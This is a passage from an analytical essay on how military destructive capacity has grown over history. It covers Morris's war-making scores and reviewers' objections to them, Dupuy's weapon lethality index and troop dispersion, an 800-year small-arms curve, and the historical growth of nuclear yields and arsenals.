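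The Western scores seem to fit. If energy capture grew at a steady rate, it passed 100,000 kilocalories in about 1909, and war-making capacity rose fiftyfold over the century. But there are no scores between 1900 and 2000, so the surge could have begun at 100,000 kilocalories or at 200,000. A better test is whether war-making capacity grew faster relative to energy capture above the threshold than below it.

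| Region and period | Energy capture (kcal per person per day) | Doublings of energy capture | Doublings of war-making capacity | War-making doublings per energy doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West, 1500–1800 | 27,000 to 38,000 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| West, 1800–1900 | 38,000 to 92,000 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| West, 1900–2000 | 92,000 to 230,000 | 1.3 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| East, 1800–1900 | 36,000 to 49,000 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
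| East, 1900–2000 | 49,000 to 104,000 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

These numbers show no threshold at 100,000 kilocalories. In the West, war-making capacity doubled about four times for each doubling of energy capture both in the twentieth century and between 1500 and 1800, when energy capture was far below the supposed threshold. If the true ratio for the twentieth century is 25:1, that century's figure falls from 4.3 doublings to 3.5.

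War-making capacity rose most steeply relative to energy capture in the East during the nineteenth century, at less than half of the threshold level. This happened because Japan copied European armies and navies, and so did not have to repeat the centuries of development behind their weapons and methods. Between 1880 and 1900, its army grew from 71,000 to 234,000 men and its navy from 15,000 to 187,000 tons.

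The Eastern energy score for 2000 is based on Japan, but the military score is based on China, where people used far less energy. Japan had largely demilitarised in 1945. A country that captures a lot of energy can build a powerful military, but its government may decide not to.

Periods of decline also give mixed support. The Western military score fell in six of the centuries that Morris measures, and energy capture fell in all six. Between 100 and 600 CE, as the Roman Empire broke up, energy capture dropped by 16% and war-making capacity by two-thirds, much as the argument about margins would predict. The Eastern military score fell in five centuries, but energy capture *rose* in four of them. One of the four, between 900 and 800 BCE, is a fall of a single hundredth of a point and means little. The others are more substantial:

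- Between 700 and 800 CE, war-making capacity fell by more than a third after a revolt crippled China's Tang dynasty.
- In the fifteenth century, it fell by a sixth. The Ming navy declined, and China made less effective use of gunpowder than Europe did.
- In the eighteenth century, it fell by a fifth as the training, organisation and supply of the Qing armies decayed. A British officer who saw Chinese forces in the 1840s thought they looked like pictures from the Hundred Years' War.

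The nomads of the Asian steppe are another exception. They captured fairly little energy, yet until about 1700 only the most efficient farming empires could defeat them. Morris calls this "the nomad anomaly". He leaves the nomads out of the Eastern scores because they rarely turned victories into lasting rule. Including them would weaken the link between energy and military power.

Energy capture probably limits military power without determining it. No society could have built aircraft carriers on 30,000 kilocalories per person per day. But at 31,000 to 33,000 kilocalories, Morris's military scores range from 0.12 for Rome in 1 CE to 0.35 for western Europe in 1700. Firearms and larger, better-organised armies account for most of the difference.

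### Reviewers' objections and Morris's answers

The historian Kenneth Pomeranz doubts that one scale can work for all periods. In *How Big Should Historians Think?* (2011), he points out that the West gains less than half a point for all its military progress between 3000 BCE and 1800 CE, but more than four times as much for using 6% more energy per person than the East in 1800. Energy capture makes up 75–90% of most total scores before the Industrial Revolution, so for that period the index largely measures how much fuel a society burned. Pomeranz would prefer separate indices for shorter periods.

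This is a serious problem for the total scores but a smaller one for doubling times, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 points is as much a doubling as a rise from 100 to 200. Rounding is a larger problem for early doubling times. Morris rounds to the nearest hundredth of a point, so rounding alone could make a score of 0.04 wrong by an eighth.

In *Developing Scales of Development*, Thomas Currie (2014), who studies cultural evolution, notes that Morris considered army sizes and weapons but did not calculate his military scores from them. Morris set the score for 2000 and derived each earlier score from later ones, so an error in the 1900 score affects every score before it. He also scored some Eastern armies by comparing them with Western ones. As Currie says, this partly assumes in advance which side was stronger.

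The estimated growth of Eastern war-making capacity in the twentieth century depends heavily on a judgement about China's score for 2000. Morris rates American capacity in that year at 20 times China's, which gives an Eastern doubling time of 27 years. Ratings by the wargame designer James Dunnigan, which Morris also reports, put American capacity at only three to five times China's. On those ratings, Eastern capacity would have doubled every 16 to 18 years.

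Morris had answered some of these objections before either review appeared. He accepts that his scores are wrong and argues that what matters is how wrong they are. If he raises all Western scores by 10% and lowers all Eastern ones by 10%, or does the reverse, the broad pattern of which side led stays the same. Changes of 20% would change that pattern, but they lead to conclusions he considers absurd, such as Rome in 1 CE being almost as developed as Japan in 1900.

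That defence is reasonable for the total scores, but it hardly tests the military ones. Morris puts the margin of error for the 1900 military score at 50%. He adds that halving every military score before 2000 would make no visible difference to the index, because those scores are so small. The totals would therefore look sound even if the early military scores were badly wrong. Currie finds it hard to judge whether margins of 10–20% are right for such a scale. Currie is reassured that city sizes, which are better documented, show much the same pattern of Eastern and Western leads, but there is no comparable check on war-making capacity.

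Pomeranz thinks energy capture is probably a better guide to military strength than to most other abilities. But he points out that many steps lie between using energy and achieving a goal, as the American defeat in Vietnam and the failures of both superpowers in Afghanistan showed. Currie argues that a single measure cannot be used to explain why development rose so steeply after the Industrial Revolution, and that studying the separate traits and the order in which they changed would be more useful.

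Morris agrees that the index "does not itself do the explaining". He uses it to establish the pattern that any explanation has to fit. He considered measuring energy alone, but decided against it because other abilities grew much faster in the twentieth century, which he attributes to new technologies. His explanation seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with calling war-making capacity a function of energy capture.

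### The projection of 5,000 points by 2100

The West scored 906 points across all four traits in 2000, and Morris expects both East and West to reach at least 5,000 by 2100. In *The Measure of Civilization*, a talk about the later book version of the index, Morris (2013) explains that this projection assumes twentieth-century rates of change will continue, and he calls it linear and conservative. But if the West gained only as many points as it did in the twentieth century, it would have about 1,640 in 2100. To come close to 5,000, its score would have to keep growing at its twentieth-century percentage rate, doubling about every 41 years.

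Projecting the total also gives a much lower result than projecting the four traits separately. If each trait repeated its twentieth-century growth, war-making capacity alone would reach 12,500 points by 2100, and the West's total would be about 33,000. The results differ because war-making capacity and information technology, the two fastest-growing traits, supplied only 8 of the West's 170 points in 1900 but 500 of its 906 in 2000. A total of 5,000 therefore implies that these two traits will grow much more slowly than before. If energy capture and city size kept growing at their twentieth-century rates, the combined score of the other two could grow only about eightfold by 2100, after growing about sixtyfold in the twentieth century.

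Morris allows that growth may not continue. He finds that past collapses all involved mass migration, epidemics, failing states, famine and changes in climate, and he warns that nuclear weapons could make another collapse far worse than any before. Recovery could also be slow. After Rome's decline, the West did not regain its military score of 100 CE until about 1500.

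## Measuring the lethality of conventional weapons

Morris scored whole armed forces by judgement, whereas an older American study used a formula to score individual weapons. It rated the standard US field howitzer of 1940 about 32,000 times as lethal as a sword. Yet even on the worst days of the fighting in Normandy in 1944, American units lost about the same share of their men as armies had lost in an average Napoleonic battle, mainly because soldiers were by then more spread out.

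The US Army commissioned *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964) from the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization as background for its planning on tactical nuclear weapons. Trevor Dupuy, a colonel and military historian, directed the work. He drew on 58 case studies by 21 authors, according to *Trevor Dupuy and Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* by The Dupuy Institute, a research group that continues his work.

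### How the index works

Dupuy's lethality index compares how deadly weapons would be under ideal conditions. The scores are only relative: a weapon that scores 40 counts as twice as lethal as one that scores 20, but neither number is a count of casualties. For most weapons, the index multiplies six factors:

lethality index = strikes per hour × targets per strike × effect of a hit × range factor × accuracy × reliability

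The effect of a hit is the chance that it disables its victim. The range factor is 1 plus the square root of the effective range in thousands of yards, so it is 1 for a sword and 3.83 for a gun that reaches 8,000 yards. Dupuy counted the targets per strike by assuming the enemy stood in a solid block, with four square feet per man. A 12-pound cannonball would then knock down a file of 12 men, and a shell whose burst covers 2,700 square feet would hit 675.

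| Weapon | Strikes per hour | Targets per strike | Effect of a hit | Range factor | Accuracy | Reliability | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 18th-century flintlock musket | 110 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.32 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 47 |
| Mid-19th-century rifle | 150 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.78 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 154 |
| First World War machine gun | 16,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.78 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 12,730 |
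| 18th-century French 12-pounder cannon | 240 | 12 | 1 | 1.71 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3,970 |
| French 75 mm gun | 150 | 675 | 1 | 3.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 340,000 |
| US 105 mm howitzer | 100 | 1,690 | 1 | 4.46 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 644,000 |

Some of the published scores differ slightly from the product of their factors.

For a tank or an aircraft, Dupuy added up the scores of its weapons and multiplied the total by the square root of its speed in miles per hour. He then added a bonus for how much enemy fire it could survive. This gives a medium tank of the Second World War about 2.2 million points, compared with 48.55 million for a 20-kiloton atomic bomb.

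Many of the inputs are guesses. Dupuy called several of them arbitrary, including the assumption that one sword stroke in five disables an opponent. He considered two formulas for range and kept the simpler one partly because its results matched his impression of how lethal the weapons were.

The assumption that men stand in solid blocks affects the scores most. The French 75 scores 86 times as high as the 12-pounder, although it fires fewer rounds an hour. Its longer range accounts for a little more than a doubling, and the larger number of targets per strike for a factor of 56. The index therefore measures what a shell would do to men packed more closely than any sensible commander would allow under shellfire.

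### Doubling times between weapons

Dupuy did not calculate doubling times. Those below use his scores and the approximate date at which each weapon came into use.

| Comparison | Rise in index | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Sword (250 BCE) to flintlock musket (1700) | 20 to 47 | 1,600 |
| Flintlock musket (1700) to rifle (1849) | 47 to 154 | 87 |
| Rifle (1849) to Springfield magazine rifle (1903) | 154 to 778 | 23 |
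| Rifle (1849) to machine gun (1914) | 154 to 12,730 | 10 |
| Machine gun (1914) to machine gun (1939) | 12,730 to 17,980 | 50 |
| 12-pounder cannon (1765) to French 75 (1897) | 3,970 to 340,000 | 21 |
| French 75 (1897) to 105 mm howitzer (1940) | 340,000 to 644,000 | 47 |
| First tanks (1916) to medium tank (1942) | 68,300 to 2,203,000 | 5 |

The doubling time of lethality can be almost anything between five and 1,600 years, depending on which two weapons are compared. Starting from the rifle of 1849, it is 23 years if the comparison ends with another rifle and ten if it ends with a machine gun. Dating the machine gun to Hiram Maxim's design of the 1880s instead of 1914 shortens the ten years to about five.

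The figure for tanks is the least reliable. Dupuy gave his First World War tank two machine guns and no cannon, while nearly all of the later tank's score comes from its 3-inch gun. Some tanks in 1916 carried cannon, so much of the apparent growth comes from his choice of example.

Comparisons within one type of weapon are fairer, and they show fast growth in the nineteenth century followed by a slowdown. Machine guns and field guns both improved slowly in the early twentieth century. Morris cites estimates that artillery became twenty times as powerful over that century, but on Dupuy's index it did not double between 1897 and 1940.

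Lethality could also fall. The arquebus, an early handgun of the fifteenth century, scores only 10, while the English longbow scores 34. Handguns did not outscore the longbow until the flintlock of the eighteenth century, some 250 years after armies began to adopt them. Armies must have valued something the index leaves out, such as how quickly a recruit could learn to shoot, since longbowmen had to train from childhood.

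Christopher Lawrence, who directs The Dupuy Institute, warns against using a later version of these scores outside the combat models Dupuy developed them for. The doubling times above rely on the scores outside those models, so they are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

### Eighteen advances and a long delay

The study also lists 18 major advances in lethality, each of which changed the nature of warfare:

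- **Before gunpowder:** the long Macedonian pike, the Roman short sword, the English longbow and the Mongol bow.
- **From 1326 to about 1700:** the cannon, the arquebus, the improved muskets and lighter guns of the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus, and the flintlock with bayonet.
- **From the 1840s to 1945:** the conoidal rifle bullet, the breech-loading rifle, breech-loading artillery, the Maxim machine gun, the high-explosive shell, the bolt-action magazine rifle, the tank, the fighter-bomber, the ballistic missile and the atomic bomb.

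The first eight advances took about 2,000 years and the last ten took about a century. Historians know more about recent weapons, which may exaggerate the contrast, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it. The last ten clustered in the 1840s, between 1883 and about 1895, in 1916–17 and in 1944–45, a pattern that a smooth growth curve would hide.

New weapons took time to make armies more dangerous. In modern times, armies typically took 15 to 20 years to adopt a weapon after its invention, and about 20 more to learn to use it well. Dupuy judged that an army had learned to use a weapon when it could attack with it confidently, cope with the enemy's countermeasures and keep its own losses down. By that standard, the machine gun took about 35 years to master. Maxim designed his in the 1880s, but the German army did not build small infantry teams around such weapons until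 1917–18.

Conservative generals were partly responsible for the slow adoption of new weapons, but so were the tight budgets and large stocks of old weapons that wars left behind. Officers also had no way to test new ideas in battle during peacetime. A French officer commissioned in 1872 at the age of 21 would have been 63 before he faced a European enemy. The US Army took 22 years to adopt its 105 mm howitzer, even though leading artillery officers wanted it from the start. A board recommended one in 1919, but Congress provided little money and the army still had plenty of French guns, so production began only in 1940.

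The time from an idea to a working prototype became much shorter during the Industrial Revolution, but armies still needed 20 years to learn to use a weapon. Field guns doubled in lethality every 21 years between 1765 and 1897. At that rate, a total delay of 35 to 40 years meant that armies were using tactics suited to guns between a quarter and a third as lethal as the latest ones. Such outdated tactics could lead to heavy losses, as in the battles of 1914–17. On the first day of the Somme in 1916, British infantry advanced upright in neat lines, and 60,000 men were killed, wounded or captured.

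### Why casualty rates did not rise with lethality

The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization estimated the combined index of all the weapons in a typical force of 100,000 men in four periods, and the area such a force occupied.

| War | Combined index (millions) | Area (square miles) | Men per square mile | Time for reserves to cross the area (hours) | Killed and wounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
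| Napoleonic wars | 5.5 | 8.05 | 12,400 | 3.0 | 15% of winners and 20% of losers, per battle |
| American Civil War | 14.3 | 10.3 | 9,700 | 3.3 | 14% per battle |
| First World War | 232.8 | 140 | 710 | 8.5 | 20.5% a day at the peak |
| Second World War | 1,280.5 | 1,727 | 58 | 3.9 | 18% a day at the peak |

Between the Napoleonic wars and the Second World War, the combined index rose 233-fold and the area 215-fold, so both doubled about every 17 years. The casualty figures for the world wars come from the heaviest days of two American campaigns, the Meuse-Argonne offensive of 1918 and Normandy in 1944. Losses on an ordinary day were far lower, so the table understates how much safer dispersion made the average soldier.

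Dispersing troops reduces the number each shell can hit. The burst of a 105 mm shell covers 6,750 square feet, enough to hit 1,690 men in Dupuy's solid block. A shell landing at random in the area held by a Napoleonic army would hit about three men. A corps in the Second World War held about 480,000 square feet per man, so only one random shell in 70 would hit anyone. In practice, gunners aimed at places where they expected people to be, which required locating them.

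The study estimates that a Napoleonic 12-pounder caused about 24 casualties in a day of battle. The French 75 caused about 28 on the worst days of 1918 and the 105 mm howitzer about 20 on the worst days of 1944, although their scores are 86 and 162 times as high as the 12-pounder's. These estimates depend on rough assumptions about which weapon caused which wound, but no plausible correction would make casualties per gun rise as much as the scores.

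Commanders can disperse their troops only so far, because they must be able to bring up reserves before the enemy breaks through. In the First World War, reserves on foot needed 8.5 hours to cross the area a corps occupied. The men were too close together for the firepower they faced but too far apart to support one another, which helps to explain the stalemate. By the Second World War, trucks had cut the crossing time to 3.9 hours, even though the distance had more than tripled.

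Dupuy derived two rules from these four cases. First, a force should occupy at least as many square miles as its combined index in millions. Second, its reserves should be able to reach any part of that area within about four hours. The Napoleonic and Second World War forces satisfy both rules, the Civil War force satisfies only the second, and the First World War force satisfies neither. Four cases are weak evidence for a general law, and Dupuy called the calculations crude and tentative.

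Later work supports the broad pattern but not every detail. The Dupuy Institute's *The Effects Of Dispersion On Combat* (2017) finds that the percentage of men lost per day was roughly constant from the 1600s to the 1800s, then fell steadily and settled at a much lower level. This partly contradicts Dupuy, whose graphs show an earlier decline. Daily rates for twentieth-century battles depend on when the analyst decides a battle began and ended. According to The Dupuy Institute's *TDI Friday Read* (2018), dispersion grew much faster than lethality leading up to the Second World War, and the two have grown at about the same rate since.

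The trend before 1800 is more doubtful. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, February 26, 2021* (2021), a post on a historian's blog, argues that gunpowder made both weapons and whole battles deadlier. It cites an estimate that 8–9% of the Roman soldiers engaged in battles between 200 and 168 BCE died. Dupuy's figures do not obviously fit that argument. If one man died for every 3.5 wounded, as he assumed, only 3–4% of the soldiers in a Napoleonic battle were killed outright. But many of the wounded died later, and ancient figures are poor, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

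Casualty rates are therefore a very poor measure of destructive capacity. Judged by the share of soldiers it hit, artillery would seem to have hardly improved since Napoleon. Its greater capacity was clear when men advanced in the open, as at the Somme. Civilians also have fewer ways to escape it, since a city cannot spread over two hundred times its area, as armies have.

### An 800-year curve for small arms

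In *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), US Army researchers Kott, Perconti and Leslie looked for a steadier trend in weapons that a single foot soldier can carry and use. They collected data on more than 120 weapons, mostly Western European and American, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles.

No single property of these weapons rises smoothly. By their figures, a Brown Bess musket of 1722 fired a ball with about 30 times the energy of a longbow's arrow, but a modern M27 assault rifle fires a bullet with only half the energy of that ball. They therefore built a composite measure, which they call a "Figure of Regularity":

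F = 0.0000011 × V² × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

V is the speed of the projectile in metres per second, D the effective range in metres, M the projectile's mass in kilograms and R the rate of fire in shots per minute. A 10% increase in range raises F by 25%, but a 10% increase in the rate of fire raises it by less than 4%.

A computer chose the exponents. Kott and his co-authors fixed the exponent for speed at 2, so that part of the formula would resemble kinetic energy, and then fitted the others together with a curve for growth over time. They tried five curves: a plain exponential, three that accelerate in different ways and one that changes pace in 1832. They preferred this one, which uses base-10 logarithms:

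log F = 1 + 0.00000827 × (year − 1200)²

The doubling time in any year is then about 18,200 divided by the number of years since 1200. It was 61 years in 1500, 30 in 1800 and 22 in 2019, when growth was about 3% a year. Growth on this curve keeps accelerating, but unlike hyperbolic growth, it never reaches infinity on a particular date.

The chosen curve fits the data only slightly better than the plain exponential, explaining 95.5% of the variation compared with 94.2%. The researchers rejected the exponential mainly because it gave the rate of fire almost no weight, which they found implausible after centuries of effort to make guns fire faster. The curve with a change of pace in 1832 fits slightly better still, at 96.1%, but it is more complicated and predicted later weapons less accurately when fitted only to early data.

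A more basic problem is that the fitting process selects whatever combination of properties rises most smoothly with time, so a smooth result is not surprising. Range, speed and rate of fire all increased greatly over 800 years, and with adjustable exponents almost any such set of properties could produce a smooth curve. The exponents also differ from curve to curve, from 1.64 to 2.70 for range and from 0.02 to 0.92 for rate of fire. The regularity describes the data, but it is weak evidence that weapons became more *useful* at a steady pace. Kott and colleagues themselves warn that raising F does not necessarily make a better weapon.

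The estimated increase in lethality from the longbow to the flintlock musket depends heavily on the measure used. The musket is only 1.4 times as lethal as the longbow on Dupuy's index, which implies a doubling time of more than a thousand years. The Brown Bess, a flintlock musket, scores about 38 times as high as the longbow on the newer measure, or a doubling about every century. It had the same effective range as the longbow, a lighter projectile and a slower rate of fire, so the whole increase comes from the speed of the ball, which the formula squares.

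The choice of weapons probably also makes the curve smoother. The series excludes weapons that need more than one person to operate, which rules out most machine guns. Dupuy gives a First World War machine gun 16 times the score of the best rifle of its day, so including these weapons would have put a large jump in the middle of the series.

The curve is better tested against weapons that were not used to choose the formula. The researchers forecast that by 2050 the best small arms will score about six times as high as the best in their data. They consider this feasible if computerised aiming extends effective range by 70%, muzzle speed rises by 10% and bullets become 80% heavier. But the best existing weapon in 2019 had only reached the level the curve gives for 1991. To catch up by 2050, the top score would have to double about every 12 years, nearly twice as fast as the curve implies.

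## Nuclear explosives and arsenals

Nuclear weapons developed unevenly rather than along a smooth curve like the one fitted to small arms. Kilogram for kilogram, the first atomic bombs were about 2,500 times as powerful as the best chemical explosive. The largest yield then rose 3,300-fold in sixteen years and has not risen since. The world's stock of warheads grew until 1986 and has since fallen by more than four-fifths, but the number available for use has been slowly rising again since 2017.

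### A jump of seven thousand years

The relative effectiveness factor of an explosive is the mass of TNT needed to match the explosion from one unit of the explosive's mass. TNT has a factor of 1 by definition, and all other chemical explosives are fairly close to that. The factor jumped with Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945. Fat Man was about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend, according to *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, a case study by the research group AI Impacts.

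The calculation assumes exponential growth from gunpowder, in about 800 CE, to hexanitrobenzene, the most powerful chemical explosive available by 1942. Round figures give the same answer. Per unit mass, gunpowder has about 0.5 times the explosive force of TNT and hexanitrobenzene about 1.8 times, which is 1.85 doublings in 1,140 years, or one every 620 years. Fat Man weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of 21,000 tons of TNT, which is about 4,500 times the force of TNT per unit mass. Going from 1.8 to 4,500 takes 11.3 doublings, or 7,000 years at the earlier rate.

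The jump is very large by every method, but the exact number means little because it depends on the choice of trend. AI Impacts still gets more than 3,000 years if it uses a straight line or leaves out gunpowder. The comparison also counts the whole weight of the nuclear bomb but only the explosive filling of the chemical ones. Fat Man contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and counting only that would put it almost 13,000 years ahead.

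Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons draw on the much stronger force that holds the nucleus together. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, estimates that nuclear reactions typically involve about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules per kilogram and uranium about 80 million. Grace lists nothing between hydrogen fuel, at 142 megajoules per kilogram, and the decay of tritium, at more than 580,000. Even an inefficient nuclear bomb could therefore be far better than any chemical one. Fat Man released only about a four-thousandth of the energy that its total weight in uranium could have supplied.

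New technologies often start out barely better than the old ones. The first jet-powered cars to beat piston-engined cars, for instance, were not much faster. Grace argues that nuclear weapons could not start this way, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass. The Davy Crockett, an American nuclear weapon, had a yield of only about ten tons of TNT, but its warhead weighed only about 25 kilograms, so it was still some 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. A reader's comment on Grace's article cites this weapon to object that weak nuclear bombs are possible, which is right about yield but hardly affects the argument about power per kilogram.

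Measurements of atomic nuclei were a much better guide to the jump in explosive power than the record of chemical explosives. By about 1939 most physicists thought a nuclear bomb was plausible, and the United States then spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP building one.

### The cost of a ton of explosive power

The early bombs look far less remarkable when measured by cost. AI Impacts compares the price of explosive power equal to one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

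| Explosive | Date | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT | about 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of one more bomb | 1946 | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development and factories | 1946 | $111,000 |
| Planned US arsenal of 3,000 weapons | 2013 | $400 |

These estimates are rough. The marginal cost of an early bomb comes from an anecdote in which a pilot tells an admiral that the bomb cost about $25 million. The chemical prices cover only the explosive, without a casing or fuse. The $400 figure was calculated as if all 3,000 planned weapons had a yield of 50 kilotons, though some are refurbished and the designers deliberately kept the yield low. If the estimates are right, the marginal cost per ton fell 42-fold between 1946 and 2013, halving about every 12 years.

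AI Impacts points out that theories in which technology improves smoothly predict steady progress in value for money much more strongly than in power per kilogram. The atomic bomb is compatible with these theories because it was not especially good value in 1945. Grace suggests that this was partly because of the war, since the United States may have kept spending more to get the bomb sooner until it was only about as cost-effective as older weapons.

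The case for power per kilogram is that an explosive has to be carried to its target. On one night in March 1945, about 280 bombers dropped about 1,700 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo. Five months later, a single bomber killed a comparable number of people in Hiroshima. Cost per ton doesn't account for the extra aircraft and crews needed for a raid like the one on Tokyo, or for the chance that defenders would shoot some of them down. Power per kilogram is therefore the better measure of what one attack could do. Cost is more relevant to how many weapons a state can afford, and its later fall helped make arsenals of tens of thousands possible.

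### The largest yield

The Department of Energy's *Proposed Declassification of the Yields of Retired Nuclear Weapons* (2000) gives official yields of 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb and 21 kilotons for the Nagasaki bomb. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union tested the 50-megaton Tsar Bomba over Novaya Zemlya. The increase from 15 kilotons to 50 megatons is 11.7 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.4 years. The maximum yield grew much faster in that period than Henry Adams's forecast of a doubling every ten years, but has grown more slowly than his forecast since.

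Most of the increase came with the hydrogen bomb. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) recounts that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had a workable design by the spring of 1951. The design used the radiation from an exploding fission bomb to compress a separate capsule of fusion fuel. The first device of this kind yielded 10 megatons in November 1952, which accounts for more than nine of the 11.7 doublings. The record then rose to 15 megatons in 1954 and 50 in 1961, so the doubling time from 1952 to 1961 was almost four years.

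Larger bombs were possible. The designers of the Tsar Bomba planned it for 100 megatons, but the physicist Andrei Sakharov had uranium parts replaced with lead to reduce fallout, and this also halved the yield. In 1954 Teller told government advisers that his laboratory was working on designs of 1,000 and 10,000 megatons. A later study found that a 10,000-megaton bomb, if exploded high in the atmosphere, could start fires across an area about the size of France. The US Air Force concluded in 1959 that a 1,000-megaton weapon might be feasible but was not desirable, partly because deadly fallout might spread beyond the enemy's borders.

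Weight was a more practical limit. A bomb's weight rises roughly in proportion to its yield, and the Tsar Bomba weighed 27 tonnes. The largest bomb that would fit inside an American B-52 had an estimated yield of 50 to 65 megatons. Missiles could carry much less, so several smaller warheads were easier to deliver than one very large warhead.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 removed the United States' last remaining way to develop very large bombs, because it allowed only underground tests. The fireball of a 50-megaton bomb has a radius of about three miles, more than the depth of the deepest mine. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, advised that underground tests would teach it little about bombs of this size.

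It is hard to say how much the treaty mattered compared with the drawbacks of the bombs themselves. In March 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, asked for the largest bomb a B-52 could carry. Later that year, defending the treaty before Congress, he said the United States had "no great interest" in such weapons. His request suggests that military doubts alone might not have stopped the programme. But the Soviet Union had already tested its design and still never deployed it in numbers, so the treaty cannot be the whole explanation. The largest American bomb today has a yield of 1.2 megatons.

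### Blast area and equivalent megatonnage

A blast spreads through a volume of air, and that volume grows with the cube of the distance. The distance at which the blast can still destroy buildings therefore grows only with the cube root of the yield, Y:

radius ∝ Y^(1/3)

destroyed area ∝ Y^(2/3)

From the Hiroshima bomb to the Tsar Bomba, yield grew 3,300-fold, the radius of destruction about 15-fold and the area destroyed about 220-fold. The record yield doubled every 1.4 years, and the record area destroyed doubled about every two years.

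Wellerstein calculates that a 10-megaton bomb does moderate damage out to 9.4 miles and a 100-megaton bomb out to 20.3 miles. The larger bomb therefore damages almost five times the area, although Wellerstein concludes from the radius that it is only slightly more than twice as damaging. The area affected by heat grows faster with yield than the area affected by blast, so the 220-fold figure is probably too low for the area that could burn.

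The same rule explains why planners preferred many smaller warheads. Fifty one-megaton bombs, spaced so that their effects do not overlap, destroy 3.7 times as much area as a single 50-megaton bomb.

Equivalent megatonnage applies this rule to a whole arsenal by adding up Y^(2/3) for every warhead, where Y is the yield in megatons. A one-megaton warhead counts as 1, the Tsar Bomba as 13.6 and the Hiroshima bomb as 0.06. Some versions give warheads above one megaton even less weight. Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2025) gives the measure from 1945 to 2010, but only for long-range weapons that a state could use in one strike, which excludes battlefield weapons and warheads in storage.

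### The American arsenal

The United States has published more about its arsenal than any other nuclear power. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives total yield for every year from 1945 to 1994. Later releases, such as a fact sheet from the Department of Energy (2021), give the number of warheads. The equivalent megatonnage in the table is calculated from those two series by assuming that all warheads in a given year had the same yield, which gives the highest value the arsenal could have had.

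| Year | Warheads | Total yield (megatons) | Average yield (kilotons) | Equivalent megatonnage (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.15 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.5 | 32 | 30 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 1,189 | 2,700 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,099 | 19,900 |
| 1965 | about 31,100 | 15,153 | 490 | 19,300 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 12,786 | 409 | 17,200 |
| 1970 | about 26,000 | 9,695 | 370 | 13,500 |
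| 1980 | about 24,000 | 5,619 | 230 | 9,100 |
| 1989 | 22,217 | 4,743 | 213 | 7,900 |
| 1994 | about 11,000 | 2,375 | 220 | 4,000 |
| 2020 | 3,750 | – | – | – |

Between 1945 and 1960 the number of American warheads doubled about every 14 months, and their total yield doubled every nine and a half months. Growth was fastest from 1953 to 1956, when hydrogen bombs entered the stockpile and total yield doubled about every five months. World energy use was then in its fastest doubling on record, which took 16 years.

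The total yield of the American arsenal peaked in 1960 and fell by almost half the next year, even though the number of warheads rose by 3,600. The government retired or converted 1,571 weapons in 1961, and they must have averaged at least six megatons each to account for the fall. Equivalent megatonnage was much steadier and probably stayed near its peak until the middle of the decade. The number of warheads peaked last, in 1967. Whether American destructive capacity was still growing in 1965 therefore depends on the measure used.

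### The world's arsenals

Figures for the rest of the world are estimates, because most governments keep theirs secret. The figures below for 1972 to 2005 come from *Nuclear Weapon Milestones (Part 2)*, a single-author compilation on Johnston's Archive. The warhead count for 2026 comes from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated estimate by the Federation of American Scientists. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) puts the combined yield of those warheads at about 2,000 megatons, equivalent to more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs.

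| Year | Warheads | Total yield (megatons) | Equivalent megatonnage (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | about 300 | 10 | 30 |
| 1960 | about 20,300 | more than 20,500 | – |
| 1972 | 44,000 | 24,000 | 29,400 |
| 1984 | 67,700 | 21,000 | 31,000 |
| 1991 | 56,200 | 17,500 | 25,800 |
| 2000 | 37,700 | 12,300 | 17,900 |
| 2005 | 30,500 | 10,000 | 14,500 |
| 2026 (usable warheads only) | 9,745 | 2,000 | 3,400 |

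Johnston's Archive estimates that the world's total yield peaked at about 27,000 megatons around 1974. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the number of warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. Equivalent megatonnage probably also peaked in the 1980s, because the spread of smaller warheads more than offset the fall in total yield. These peaks came later than the American ones because the Soviet Union was still catching up. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997), it trailed the United States in warhead numbers by six to ten years during the build-up.

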